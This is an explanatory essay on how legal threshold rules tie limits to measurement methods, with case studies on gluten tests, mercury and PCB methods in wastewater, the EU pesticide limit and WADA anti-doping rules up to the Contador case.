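# Fixed Reference Methods and Best Available Methods in Threshold Rules

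## What does a threshold rule measure, and how can it specify the method?

A threshold rule forbids something, or triggers a duty, once a measured quantity reaches a stated level. Food law limits the gluten in bread labelled gluten-free, water law limits the mercury in a factory's discharge, and anti-doping law punishes an athlete whose sample contains a banned drug. Some recent laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) demand safeguards or a halt above a certain level of ability. Measuring methods improve over time and often disagree. The people who write a rule can tie it to one method, require the most sensitive method available at the time, or choose a workable design in between.

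The choice of method alone can determine whether a product is legal. Gluten is the group of storage proteins in wheat, rye and barley that damages the gut of people with coeliac disease, and gluten-free food may contain at most 20 milligrams of it per kilogram (mg/kg). Huang, Ahola and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Barley Contaminants in Gluten-Free Oats by Four Gluten ELISA Kits*, mixed barley flour into clean oat flour until each kilogram held 16 mg of barley gluten, which is under the limit. Two of the four commercial test kits also gave results under the limit, 17.4 mg/kg for Total Gluten and 13.0 for Morinaga. The other two, R5 and G12, gave 80.1 and 84.9, about four times the limit. R5, the test that the international standard designates, gave 24.5 for a flour with only 4 mg/kg, so an inspector who followed the standard would reject an oat flour with a fifth of the permitted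 gluten.

### The parts of a rule and who controls them

The substance or property, the number and the method can each change independently, and different bodies often control them. The gluten limit is part of Codex Alimentarius, the international food code run by the United Nations' food and health agencies. Committees for particular groups of foods write the provisions and the numbers. Under Codex Alimentarius' *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods*, every provision should come with a method for use in a dispute. A food committee normally proposes the method, a separate committee on methods of analysis reviews and endorses it, and the full Commission adopts it. A standards organisation such as ISO often owns the written procedure and can withdraw it.

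American water law divides the work differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) memorandum *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits* (Hanlon, 2007) explains that, for mercury, states adopt the water quality criteria, EPA approves the methods, and the authority that issues a discharge permit writes the limit into it and can specify which approved method the holder must use.

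Whoever controls the method also has some control over how strict the limit is. For barley in oats, the R5 kit reads 80.1 where the Morinaga kit reads 13.0. If Codex replaced R5 with Morinaga, the limit for barley in oats would loosen roughly sixfold, even if the figure in the standard stayed at 20 and nobody voted for a weaker limit.

### How small an amount can a method see?

Every instrument gives slightly different readings when it measures the same thing twice, and it gives some reading even for a sample that contains none of the substance being measured (a "blank"). A method's detection limit is the smallest amount it can reliably tell apart from none. Its limit of quantification, which is always higher, is the smallest amount it can measure with a stated precision.

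Most current definitions go back to a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie, which NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* summarises (NIST is the American standards institute where Currie worked). Let σ be the standard deviation of the blank's readings. Currie first set a line for deciding that something is there, high enough that a blank crosses it only 5% of the time:

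critical level = 1.64 σ

A sample whose true content lies exactly on that line will read below it half the time, so the line is no guide to what the method can be trusted to find. To miss a real signal only 5% of the time, the true amount must lie a further 1.64 σ up:

detection limit = 3.29 σ

For a measurement with a relative standard deviation of 10%, the amount must be ten times the noise:

limit of quantification = 10 σ

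These multiples assume that the analyst knows the blank well and that the noise stays constant. If the analyst has to measure a fresh blank beside each sample and subtract it, the noise of the two readings combines, and all three multiples grow by a factor of √2, to 2.33 σ, 4.65 σ and 14.1 σ.

Before proposing his definitions, Currie applied eight published formulas for the "detection limit" to one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1000. A statute that forbids any "detectable" amount without defining the term could therefore mean any limit in that range.

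EPA's *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016) requires a laboratory to add a known small amount of the substance to at least seven portions of clean water and put them through the whole method on at least three separate days. The laboratory then multiplies the standard deviation S of the results by Student's t, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from a few readings. At 99% confidence, t is 3.143 for seven replicates and 2.365 for a hundred.

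Take an invented laboratory that adds 2.0 parts per trillion (ppt) of mercury to seven portions and reads 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.1, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.2. The standard deviation is 0.216, so

limit from spiked samples = t × S = 3.143 × 0.216 = 0.68 ppt

The laboratory also runs seven blanks and reads 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation 0.129, so

limit from blanks = 0.4 + 3.143 × 0.129 = 0.81 ppt

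EPA takes the greater of the two, 0.81 ppt. Multiplying the standard deviation of the spiked samples by Currie's factor of ten gives a limit of quantification near 2.2 ppt. Between 0.81 and 2.2 ppt, the laboratory can say that mercury is present but cannot say with much confidence how much there is.

In this example, traces of mercury in the laboratory set the limit, so a better instrument would not help much. EPA added blanks to the calculation in 2016 because, as its *Method Detection Limit* explains, background contamination can matter more than the instrument once detectors are sensitive enough. EPA's formula controls only the risk of false alarms, so what it calls a detection limit is closer to Currie's critical level. The figure is also rough, since with seven replicates chance alone can roughly halve or double it. Laboratories recalculate it every year, and EPA generally lets them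 keep the old value if the new one is between half and twice as large.

### Four designs

A named-method rule specifies the test. A fixed-number rule keeps a limit that was set at what methods could detect at the time. A performance-criteria rule accepts any method that meets stated standards of sensitivity and precision. Under a best-available-method rule, a confirmed finding by the most sensitive current method counts, whatever the amount. Much of anti-doping law works this way, while European Union rules on banned veterinary drugs moderate this approach with action levels.

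Suppose the best gluten tests can detect as little as 5 mg/kg, and a new test can then detect as little as 0.5 mg/kg. The oat flour with 16 mg/kg of barley gluten would fare as follows.

| Design | The rule as it might read for gluten | Verdict at a detection limit of 5 mg/kg | Verdict at 0.5 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-method rule | At most 20 mg/kg by R5 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Fixed-number rule | At most 20 mg/kg, once the least that tests could detect | Legal, if the test is accurate | The same |
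| Performance-criteria rule | At most 20 mg/kg by any test that meets the criteria | Depends on the criteria | The same |
| Best-available-method rule | No gluten that the most sensitive test can confirm | Illegal | Illegal, and so are much cleaner flours |

The tenfold gain makes very little difference for this flour. Under the named-method rule the new test doesn't count, and even a more sensitive version of R5 would still read about 80, because its error is unrelated to sensitivity. The fixed-number row covers a hypothetical legislature that copied its limit from an old test. The flour used to pass because that test couldn't detect the gluten, and it still passes now that the gluten can be detected.

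In the performance-criteria row, the result depends on which criteria the drafters chose. If they require only sensitivity, all four of Huang and colleagues' kits qualify, since each can quantify 5 mg/kg or less, and whether the flour passes depends on which kit the laboratory uses. Adding a precision criterion would not exclude R5. Its repeated readings of this flour were consistently wrong, but they varied by less than a tenth, which is less than Morinaga's did. A recovery criterion would separate the kits. Recovery is the share of a known added amount that a test reports, and Huang and colleagues treated 50 to 150% as satisfactory. R5 recovered 501% and G12 531%, so a rule requiring that range would exclude both, and the flour would pass.

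Of the four rules, only the best-available-method rule creates new offenders after the tenfold improvement. Flour with 2 mg/kg is legal before it and illegal afterward, though neither the flour nor the text of the rule has changed.

Mercury in water is a case where a method's sensitivity decides the matter. According to Hanlon, the two methods that EPA approved in 1974 can measure mercury only down to 200 ppt, while most states' criteria lie between 1 and 50 ppt. A factory that discharged 30 ppt into a river with a 12 ppt criterion could use either method and truthfully report that it "did not detect" mercury, despite being well over the criterion. Method 1631E, which EPA approved in 2002, can quantify 0.5 ppt. Hanlon asked for any approved method that was "sufficiently sensitive" rather than requiring 1631E for everyone. A method qualifies if its limit of quantification is at or below the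 criterion, or if its limit is higher but the discharge contains enough mercury for it to measure. A method of the second kind can show that a factory exceeds the criterion but not that it meets it. EPA (2015) describes the later rule that extended this test from mercury to other pollutants. Where no approved method can measure down to the limit in a permit, EPA tells the permit holder to use the most sensitive approved method, which adds a small element of the best-available design.

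### The Codex method types

The mercury methods all measure the same element but differ in the smallest amount they can detect, whereas the gluten kits differ in which substances they respond to. Codex accounts for this distinction by classifying methods into four types.

A Type I method is a defining method. Codex guidance says its value "can only be arrived at in terms of the method per se", and it is the only way to establish the accepted value. Where no Type I method applies, Codex designates a Type II method for disputes and for calibrating other methods. Codex reserves the label "reference method" for Type II, although Type I methods also settle disputes. Type III methods are approved alternatives for routine control. One Type II method can have several Type III alternatives, and Codex expects them all to lead to the same decision about whether a product complies. Type IV methods are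 traditional or recent procedures that are tentative because they still lack enough validation data.

A provision can have only one Type I method, unless two are identical in substance or both are needed to get the result. It cannot also have a Type II or III method. Codex Alimentarius' *Amendments to the Procedural Manual* allows committees to replace a named method with general performance criteria only for Types II and III, so a rule that uses a Type I method must name the method.

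Committees know that a Type I listing is hard to undo. In 2026 several Latin American countries argued that a method for measuring protein in quinoa was robust enough for Type I. Leprêtre reported in the *World Food Regulation Review* that the methods committee kept it at Type IV, partly because another method was moving toward validation and a Type I listing would have made it difficult to switch.

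### Quantities that a method defines

A quantity can depend on how it is measured. One of Codex's own examples is the Howard mould count. An analyst examines a tomato product under a microscope and reports the percentage of fields of view that contain more than a set length of mould filament. The mould is real, but the percentage depends on the size of the field and on the set length of filament. Different microscope settings give different percentages, and none of them is the true one.

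Loss on drying works in a similar way. The analyst weighs a sample, heats it, and weighs it again. The lost weight is mostly water, plus whatever else evaporates at that temperature. In 2026 the Codex methods committee had two methods for oils from microbes, one that heats the oil to 103°C and another that heats it to 130°C. Leprêtre reports that the methods committee sent the question back to the committee on fats and oils, which could either write two separate provisions, each with its own temperature and number, or choose one method.

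Five-day biochemical oxygen demand is a standard measure of sewage pollution. The analyst seals a water sample in a bottle and measures how much dissolved oxygen its microbes use in five days. If the convention were seven days, every figure would be higher. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists biochemical oxygen demand as a "method-defined analyte", along with oil and grease, turbidity and temperature, and EPA's procedure for calculating detection limits excludes it. Whether an AI model's ability is also method-defined is disputed.

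EPA's approved method for measuring oil and grease in wastewater extracts the greasy material with the solvent hexane and weighs it. A newer method, ASTM D7575, catches the material on a membrane and measures it with infrared light, without a solvent. EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2013) found the new method's recovery and precision as good as or better than the old one's over the range where it works. The two methods gave generally very close results on 13 kinds of wastewater. EPA still refused to approve the new method for nationwide use, partly for technical reasons such as its narrower range (up to 200 milligrams per litre, against 1,000). The reason it called more important was that two methods for a method-defined quantity "by definition" cannot measure the same thing. Hundreds of thousands of permits contain an oil and grease limit,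 and a permit holder could have moved in or out of compliance by changing the test.

EPA acknowledged that a flat ban on new techniques for such quantities would leave little room for better technology. It considered approving D7575 for any permit holder who could show with side-by-side tests that the two methods agreed on their own wastewater. State authorities replied that reviewing the data would be a huge burden, and EPA dropped the idea in favour of case-by-case decisions.

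### Gluten

Codex lists R5 as a Type I method, which puts gluten in the same class as loss on drying. Gluten is less purely defined by its method, though, because the proteins exist whether or not anybody tests for them. Huang and colleagues knew how much gluten was in their flour because they had added it, but nobody knows the amount in an ordinary food. There is no certified reference material to calibrate the tests against, and the kits disagree because of how they work.

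R5 is a "sandwich" antibody test. One antibody, fixed to a plate, binds a gluten protein. A second antibody, carrying an enzyme that produces a colour, then binds another site on the same protein. The laboratory compares the strength of the colour with that produced by known amounts of gliadin, the alcohol-soluble part of wheat gluten, and doubles the result to account for the part that alcohol does not dissolve.

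The antibody is the first source of disagreement. R5 binds strongly to a short sequence repeated in one group of barley proteins, the C-hordeins, so barley gluten produces far more colour than the same weight of wheat gluten. It does not detect another barley group, the D-hordeins. G12 targets a different sequence and gave a reading of 9.8 mg/kg even for Huang and colleagues' oats with no barley added. When Huang and colleagues calibrated all four kits with barley protein instead of the makers' standards, the readings for the 16 mg/kg flour fell between 10.2 and 15.7 mg/kg, and the flour passed on every kit. This calibration works only if the inspector already knows that the contaminant is barley, and inspectors usually don't know this.

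The second source is doubling, which is correct only if gluten is half alcohol-soluble protein (prolamin) and half the other kind (glutelin). *Challenges in Gluten Analysis* reports ratios of prolamin to glutelin between 1.5 and 3.1 in common wheat and between 6.3 and 8.2 in rye. If the ratio is r, the correct multiplier is 1 + 1/r, which is 1.3 to 1.7 for wheat and less than 1.2 for rye. Doubling therefore overstates the gluten in both, even when the test has measured the prolamin perfectly. In some wheat starches the ratio is as low as 0.2, so the correct multiplier is 6 and doubling gives a third of the actual gluten.

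The choice between the R5 and G12 tests may not often change whether a food meets the gluten limit. In *Comparison of R5 and G12 Antibody-Based ELISA*, Hochegger, Mayer and Prochaska (2015) ran both tests on 43 food samples at Austria's official laboratory, and the two agreed about the 20 mg/kg limit in 41 of them. One of the exceptions was a buckwheat flour that measured 19.1 mg/kg by R5 and 24.3 by G12, a gap within the laboratory's 30% measurement uncertainty. But they used the same extraction for both tests, which removes one of the usual reasons for disagreement. The tests perform much worse on barley. In *Development of a barley reference material for gluten analysis*, the R5 and G12 results had a correlation of only 0.52, and R5 reported up to 166.8 grams of gluten per 100 grams of material, which is impossible.

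Gluten is even harder to measure in fermented and hydrolysed foods, such as beer, soy sauce and malt extract, because fermentation and hydrolysis cut proteins into pieces. A sandwich test needs two binding sites on the same molecule, as *Barley based gluten free beer* explains, and a short fragment may have only one. The test then detects little or no gluten, although the fragments may still do harm. A competitive test needs only one site. Fragments from the food compete with gluten on the plate for a limited supply of antibody, so a weaker colour means more gluten in the food.

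Regulators disagree about whether that is good enough. The *Statement of the Prolamin Working Group on the Determination of Gluten*, from a group of coeliac disease and gluten specialists, judges the competitive R5 test suitable for products such as beer, although the test may miss the smallest fragments and lacks a perfect standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not accept it. FDA's *Food Labeling; Gluten-Free Labeling of Fermented or Hydrolyzed Foods* (2020) says the agency knows of no scientifically valid method for measuring gluten in these foods in terms of intact protein. FDA kept its definition of "gluten-free", so the limit still applies to the beer, but it now checks compliance using records that manufacturers must keep to show that the food or its ingredients were gluten-free before fermentation or hydrolysis began.

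### What "best available" can mean

The phrase "best available method" is clear for mercury, where a better method detects smaller amounts of the same element. It has no clear meaning for loss on drying, because drying in an oven at 130°C is not an improved version of drying at 103°C.

Which gluten test is best depends on what one wants from it. Among Huang and colleagues' four kits, Morinaga has the lowest limit of quantification, but it was designed to find wheat allergens and also responds to water-soluble proteins that are not gluten. Total Gluten came closest to the known content of the 16 mg/kg flour. *Ensuring Gluten-Free Safety* describes R5 as specific for the sequences that are toxic in coeliac disease, which are arguably what the limit is meant to control, but R5's result was off by a factor of five. When the Codex methods committee reviewed allergen tests in 2026, it noted that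 no single method performed best across all foods and kinds of processing. A legislature that wrote "the best available method" into a gluten rule would leave a laboratory or a court to decide which quantity the rule limits, and for barley in oats that decision can change the result about sixfold.

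## What happens when a rule keeps one method or one old detection limit?

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are a family of 209 compounds that manufacturers once sold as insulating fluids for transformers and other electrical equipment. They break down very slowly, build up in fish and probably cause cancer in people. The United States banned their manufacture in 1979, but because of a named-method rule, American factories and sewage works still test their wastewater for PCBs with a method designed around seven commercial mixtures from before the ban. The European Union's limit on pesticides in drinking water, a fixed-number rule, is almost as old and has had quite different effects.

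### What the approved PCB test looks for

The seven mixtures were sold under the trade name Aroclor, and each had a fairly consistent recipe. Method 608.3, the only method that EPA has approved for PCBs in wastewater, relies on that consistency. A gas chromatograph separates the compounds in the sample, and a detector that responds to chlorine records them as a series of peaks. The analyst compares the peaks with the patterns of the seven Aroclors and, if one matches, reports how much of that Aroclor the sample contains.

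EPA put the seven Aroclors on its list of priority pollutants in 1976. According to EPA's *Clean Water Act Methods Update Rule 22 for the Analysis of Contaminants* (2024), they were the only PCB mixtures for which the agency then had valid methods. Measuring the 209 individual PCB compounds, called congeners, was impractical with the affordable instruments of the time.

After forty years in soil or river mud, PCBs from an Aroclor no longer match the original mixture, because some congeners evaporate, dissolve or break down faster than others. Other PCBs never came from an Aroclor, such as PCB-11, a by-product of making certain yellow pigments. EPA's *PCB Congeners by Low-Resolution GC-MS* explains that a test for Aroclors is therefore likely to report too little PCB in a sample, or none. EPA warns that such results "can create false confidence that PCBs are not present".

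The method is also far too insensitive. Its published detection limit for one of the mixtures, Aroclor 1242, is 65 ppt. EPA's recommended criterion for PCBs in rivers and lakes is 0.064 ppt, about a thousand times lower. The criterion aims to keep the added risk of cancer to one in a million for people who drink the water and eat the fish. As with the old mercury methods, a factory could discharge far more than the criterion and report that it had detected nothing. For example, it could discharge 32 ppt, which is 500 times the criterion. Unless the river diluted that discharge at least 500-fold, the factory alone would push the water over the criterion. EPA's requirement to use a "sufficiently sensitive" method doesn't help, because it applies only to the choice among approved methods, and PCBs have only one.

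### Method 1668

EPA began work on a better method, Method 1668, in 1995. It at first covered 13 congeners that the World Health Organization (WHO) had labelled toxic, and since 1999 it has covered all 209. Before preparing the sample, the laboratory adds known amounts of PCBs made with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. These behave almost exactly like ordinary PCBs, so if the preparation loses a quarter of them, the analyst can assume that it also lost a quarter of the sample's own PCBs and correct for the loss. A high-resolution mass spectrometer distinguishes the added PCBs from the sample's own by weight.

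EPA used Method 1668 in national surveys of sewage sludge and of fish from lakes. It was free to do so because a survey creates no legal duty for anyone. EPA's *Not Approved Under 40 CFR Part 136* explains that a method has to go through rulemaking, with an opportunity for public comment, before it can be used nationwide in compliance monitoring. EPA proposed Method 1668C, the latest revision, in September 2010 as part of a larger package. In May 2012 it adopted most of the package but put off a decision on 1668C, and it has not approved the method since.

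EPA reported that thirty-five individuals and organisations had commented on 1668C. Three states, a laboratory and a laboratory organisation supported it. Industry groups opposed it, and most of their criticisms concerned the study that tested the method in several laboratories. They said that the raw data for wastewater and sludge were poor and that the study had left out soil and sediment, which the method is also meant to cover. They also objected that the study had used only one "Youden pair" (two portions with slightly different concentrations) for each kind of sample. Comparing a laboratory's results for the two portions helps to separate consistent bias from random scatter, but a single pair gives little to compare. The critics also said that the detection limits were wrong for congeners that leave the chromatograph together, and that the calculation of the limits ignored contamination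 in the laboratory.

Contamination is a serious problem at these levels because PCBs are present in dust, air and equipment, and a total for 209 congeners adds up 209 small errors. If a laboratory's blank contains 0.0005 ppt of each congener, the total is 0.10 ppt, so clean water would seem to exceed the 0.064 ppt criterion.

A false result of that kind matters more in a discharge permit than in a survey. A factory that exceeds its permit limit violates the Clean Water Act even if it wasn't at fault, and the government or a private citizen can sue based on the factory's own monitoring reports. If two competent laboratories can get different results from the same sample, the factory's lawyers will ask for both results to contest the violation. Another objection was that high-resolution mass spectrometers are expensive, and many laboratories that do routine wastewater work don't own one.

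As evidence of the method's performance, EPA cited a comparison in which two laboratories identified and measured 151 congeners in samples from the Passaic River in New Jersey. Their results for a certified reference material were accurate to within 15%. Recoveries ranged from 90 to 124% and averaged 105%, and precision ranged from 4.2 to 23%. EPA considered this as good as other approved methods achieve. But two laboratories are a small sample, and EPA vouched for the method only when "an experienced laboratory" runs it.

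The old method would have failed the scrutiny applied to its rival. When several laboratories tested Method 608, the predecessor of 608.3, in the late 1970s, the organisers rejected roughly 20% of the Aroclor data for poor accuracy. According to EPA, laboratories also failed to detect PCBs in samples just spiked with fresh Aroclor, the easiest case for the method.

EPA treated new methods consistently. In the same 2012 rule, it also held back methods for flame retardants and for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, until it had more validation data. But for PCBs, postponing the decision left a worse method in force. The objectors only had to show that 1668C was not yet good enough, even if Method 608 was no better. Some of them had asked EPA to first revise its procedure for calculating detection limits. EPA (2017) did so in the same rule that approved Method 608.3, an update of the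 old test that kept the seven Aroclors.

### Method 1628

EPA eventually developed a third method, Method 1628, with the objections in mind. It uses labelled PCBs as 1668 does, but with a low-resolution mass spectrometer of a kind that many laboratories already have. EPA wanted it to be more sensitive than 608.3 "but not so sensitive that it is susceptible to background contamination issues". EPA deliberately gave up some sensitivity so that a typical laboratory could run the method and fewer results would be disputed.

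In the validation study, which EPA completed in 2020, twelve laboratories tested nine kinds of water and wastewater, three sediments, three sewage sludges and three species of fish. EPA concluded that the method worked in all of these materials and performed similarly across the congeners, including the many for which the laboratory adds no labelled version. This is much broader evidence than the Passaic River comparison, and it at least partly addresses the complaint about missing soils and sediments.

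In December 2024, EPA proposed to approve Method 1628 and withdraw the seven Aroclors from its list. Permits would instead refer to individual congeners or to "Total PCBs", the sum of all congeners the laboratory detects. A congener below its detection limit counts as zero. EPA chose zero because any other value would give a clean blank a positive total.

That convention makes total PCBs partly a method-defined quantity, because the total depends on how sensitive the method is. If a sample contained 100 congeners at 0.5 ppt each, a method that can detect 1 ppt of each congener would give a total of zero, while a method that can detect 0.1 ppt would give 50 ppt. A more sensitive successor to Method 1628 would therefore raise some factories' totals.

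Public comments on the proposal closed on 24 March 2025, and EPA's *Methods Update Rules* still listed it as proposed in late February 2026. The proposal also contains new tests for PFAS, a large group of persistent fluorinated chemicals, but it does not appear among the planned PFAS rules in *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes PFAS Rulemakings* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. This omission is weak evidence, since the firm was not specifically listing rules about test methods. Still, Method 608.3 seems likely to be the approved test at the end of 2026, sixteen years after EPA first proposed a replacement.

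Even a final rule would take years to reach every factory. Permits usually last five years, so if EPA issued a rule at the end of 2026, some factories could still be testing for Aroclors in 2031. States can move sooner, and some already required Method 1668 in permits before the 2012 decision. EPA says that states may also require Method 1628 in permits while the method awaits approval. Two factories with the same discharge can therefore face different tests if they are in different states.

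### Why the law names an edition

The Clean Water Act requires EPA to publish test procedures by regulation, and EPA lists them in Part 136 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. For most of them, hundreds in all, the regulation only cites a document that EPA, a standards organisation or an instrument maker has published elsewhere. Citing a method this way, called incorporation by reference, gives it the force of law. When a commenter worried in 2012 that a method in a separate document would carry less weight, EPA replied that it was just as enforceable as one printed in the regulation.

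A rule's reference to a published method can be dated or undated. A dated reference names one edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until somebody amends the rule. An undated reference points to the current edition, so the law changes whenever the publisher revises its document. American federal regulations have to use dated references because the rules on incorporation by reference allow only the edition that the government approved. The main reason is democratic, since an undated reference would let a private committee tighten or loosen a legal limit without public notice. A factory could also break the law by missing a new edition.

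One of EPA's colour tests illustrates the risk. The colour of wastewater depends on its acidity, so the test must be done at a fixed pH (a measure of acidity). EPA originally approved the test at pH 7.6. The 2011 version from the Standard Methods Committee, which publishes a widely used handbook of water tests, uses pH 7.0. EPA approved that version in 2017 but told permit holders in a footnote to keep using 7.6. If the regulation had cited the "current edition", the meaning of every colour limit in a permit could have changed in 2011, and few people outside the laboratories would have noticed.

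Dated references also create a lot of work. Most of the handbook revisions in the 2017 rule made no substantive difference, yet each needed a federal rulemaking, and versions dated 2011 took legal effect only in September 2017. EPA counts its December 2024 proposal as the 24th update to Part 136 since 1973, or about one every two years. That is a respectable pace for a federal regulation, but the PCB case shows that it doesn't guarantee timely updates to any particular test. Each update covers only what EPA has validated and can get through public comment, so a contested method can be left out of one update after another.

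EPA is also slow to remove old methods from the list. In 2012 it approved a new revision of its oil and grease method but kept the previous one, partly because many permits named it. It didn't propose withdrawing the older version until December 2024. The same proposal would remove colour-based tests for twelve metals, for which the main accrediting body knew of no accredited laboratory. It would also remove a method whose owner, the instrument maker Waters, no longer gives copies to the public. That method remains an approved way to comply with federal law until EPA finishes the rule.

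The regulation lets laboratories modify an approved method to lower its detection limit or reduce interference, provided that they keep its basic chemistry. For instance, EPA accepted that a laboratory could view the plasma torch in a metals test end-on instead of from the side, which makes the test more sensitive for some metals. A laboratory can also modify Method 608.3 to detect smaller amounts of Aroclor. But even a considerably improved version would still measure Aroclors rather than congeners, so it could still miss the weathered PCBs.

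### The European limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre

The European Community's drinking water directive of 1980 limited each pesticide to 0.1 micrograms per litre (µg/L), or 100 ppt, and all pesticides together to 0.5 µg/L. Legislators thought drinking water should contain no pesticides, and they used 0.1 µg/L as a practical substitute for zero because it was close to the smallest amount of the common chlorinated insecticides that laboratories could then detect. Toxicologists did not calculate either limit. The directives of 1998 and 2020 kept both.

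The legal limit never exactly matched detection limits. The 1998 directive called for laboratories to have a detection limit of a quarter of the legal limit, but noted that this might not yet be possible for every pesticide. Laboratories today can measure many pesticides at a few ppt. Water with 50 ppt of a weedkiller, which a laboratory in 1980 might well have reported as clean, now clearly tests positive and is still legal. If the aim was water with no detectable pesticide, the limit has become looser as instruments have improved.

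A limit based on health starts from the dose that a person can take in every day for life without appreciable harm. WHO's guidelines for drinking water use this formula for most pesticides:

guideline value = tolerable daily dose × body weight × share allotted to water ÷ daily water consumption

WHO assumes a 60 kg adult who drinks 2 litres a day. For the weedkiller atrazine, it allows 20 µg per kilogram of body weight and allots 20% of the total to water:

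20 × 60 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 120 µg/L, which WHO rounds to 100

For the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the tolerable dose is 0.1 µg per kilogram. People get most of it from food, so WHO allots only 1% to water:

0.1 × 60 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.03 µg/L

| Pesticide | WHO guideline value (µg/L) | The 1980 European limit of 0.1 µg/L compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Atrazine (with related breakdown products) | 100 | 1,000 times stricter |
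| 2,4-D, a weedkiller | 30 | 300 times stricter |
| Aldrin and dieldrin, combined | 0.03 | More than 3 times looser |

So the uniform limit was very strict for atrazine and not strict enough for dieldrin. The limit for atrazine is still very strict, which may not be a problem. For dieldrin, the 1998 directive set a lower limit of 0.03 µg/L, which also applies to aldrin, heptachlor and heptachlor epoxide. This only partly fixed the problem, because the European limit applies to each substance separately, while WHO's value applies to aldrin and dieldrin together. Water containing 0.03 µg/L of each would be legal at twice the WHO value.

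European law applies the same 0.1 µg/L limit to pesticides in groundwater as in drinking water. In 2004 the European Commission refused to keep atrazine on the list of permitted pesticides, saying that the monitoring data did not show that atrazine and its breakdown products would stay below 0.1 µg/L in groundwater over large areas. Whether European farmers could use one of the world's main weedkillers therefore depended on a figure that began in the 1970s as a rough description of what laboratory equipment could detect.

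Critics of the limit, including pesticide manufacturers, say it has little to do with health. Water companies pay for filters to remove traces hundreds of times smaller than any amount known to cause harm, and pass the cost on to customers. Judged by the WHO values alone, this criticism is reasonable for atrazine or 2,4-D.

The defence of the 0.1 µg/L limit is partly that health-based values change too. WHO's guideline for atrazine was 2 µg/L in 1993 and rose to 100 µg/L in 2011 after a new assessment. The American legal limit for the same chemical is 3 µg/L. A European legislator following the toxicology would have had to choose among figures that differ fifty-fold, and then perhaps choose again. Reassessments can also lower a value, and groundwater can take decades to clear once a pesticide is in it, so keeping pesticides out is safer than finding out later that the tolerable dose was set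 too high. This precautionary argument doesn't depend on 0.1 µg/L being the risk level for any particular substance.

Simplicity is another important advantage of a single limit. Europe has licensed hundreds of pesticides, and many of them break down into further substances that the limit can cover. A new pesticide has a limit on the day it reaches the market. A water company that finds 0.3 µg/L of something unfamiliar knows that it has to act, without waiting for a committee to set a tolerable dose. The cap of 0.5 µg/L on the total also gives some protection against mixtures, which substance-by-substance toxicology handles poorly. Legislators have had to make special provision for only four substances since 1980.

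But neither precaution nor simplicity explains why the limit should be 0.1 µg/L. A limit of 0.05 or 0.5 µg/L would be just as simple. If the aim is still to have no detectable pesticide in water, the limit should have fallen at least tenfold by now. If the aim is to protect health, the limit should differ between pesticides. The best argument for 0.1 today is probably that it is already in place. Water companies have built their treatment works around it, and regulators have decades of results to compare with it. A politician who proposed changing it would have to defend either more pesticide in drinking water or higher water bills.

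A fixed number also allows the test method to improve, which the American PCB rule does not. The European limit applies to any pesticide, including those that no laboratory could measure in 1980. If a new method finds 0.2 µg/L of a weedkiller that older tests missed, the water is over the limit, and the supplier can't defend itself by saying that the approved test found nothing.

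## What happens when any detection by the best method counts?

The European pesticide limit allows a trace of 0.01 µg/L, however easily a laboratory can detect it. Anti-doping law has no such limit for most banned drugs. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the code for Olympic and many other sports and accredits the laboratories that test the samples. Under its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, "any reported quantity" of a prohibited substance in an athlete's sample is normally a violation. The laboratory has to confirm the finding in a second portion of the sample unless the athlete waives the check. The athlete's intent matters only later, when a tribunal decides on the ban.

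### Substances with and without a threshold

WADA does set thresholds for a minority of substances, mostly ones that athletes may use in limited amounts or that the body makes itself. Athletes may inhale the asthma drug salbutamol, for instance, up to a maximum dose, and WADA's threshold for it is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine (ng/mL). To allow for measurement error, the laboratory reports a positive test only above a somewhat higher figure, the decision limit. WADA calculates it with the same factor of 1.64 that Currie used for his critical level:

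decision limit = threshold + 1.64 × largest permitted uncertainty

For salbutamol, the largest permitted uncertainty is 100 ng/mL. The formula gives 1,164 ng/mL, which WADA rounds up to 1,200.

The rest of the prohibited list consists of non-threshold substances. Most are synthetic drugs that the body cannot make, so WADA treats even a trace as evidence that the athlete took the drug. A laboratory with poor equipment would miss many users. To prevent this, WADA sets a minimum required performance level for these substances, which is the concentration that every accredited laboratory must be able to detect and identify in routine work.

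WADA requires laboratories to be able to detect a substance at this level, and sets no limit on how much more sensitive their methods may be. People often mistake the level for a permitted amount, but WADA explains in its technical document on the subject that it is neither a threshold nor a detection limit, and that a smaller amount can still produce a positive test.

### The Contador case

Alberto Contador, a Spanish cyclist, won the Tour de France in July 2010. On a rest day four days before the finish, he gave a urine sample in the French city of Pau, and a laboratory in Cologne found 50 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL) of clenbuterol in it. Clenbuterol is another asthma drug. Some athletes take it to build muscle and lose fat, and some farmers illegally give it to cattle to make the meat leaner. In 2010 WADA required laboratories to be able to detect 2 nanograms per millilitre (2,000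 pg/mL) of it, 40 times the concentration the Cologne laboratory had found. The laboratory then reanalysed samples from 22, 24 and 25 July and found 16, 7 and 17 pg/mL.

The Spanish cycling federation acquitted Contador in February 2011. WADA and the International Cycling Union (UCI) appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), where three arbitrators ruled a year later. Contador didn't dispute the laboratory's result, so the violation was already established. The remaining question was where the clenbuterol came from. An athlete could escape the ban by showing how the drug got into his body and that he was not at fault, or shorten it by showing that he was only slightly at fault. The standard was the balance of probability, meaning that his account had to be more likely than not.

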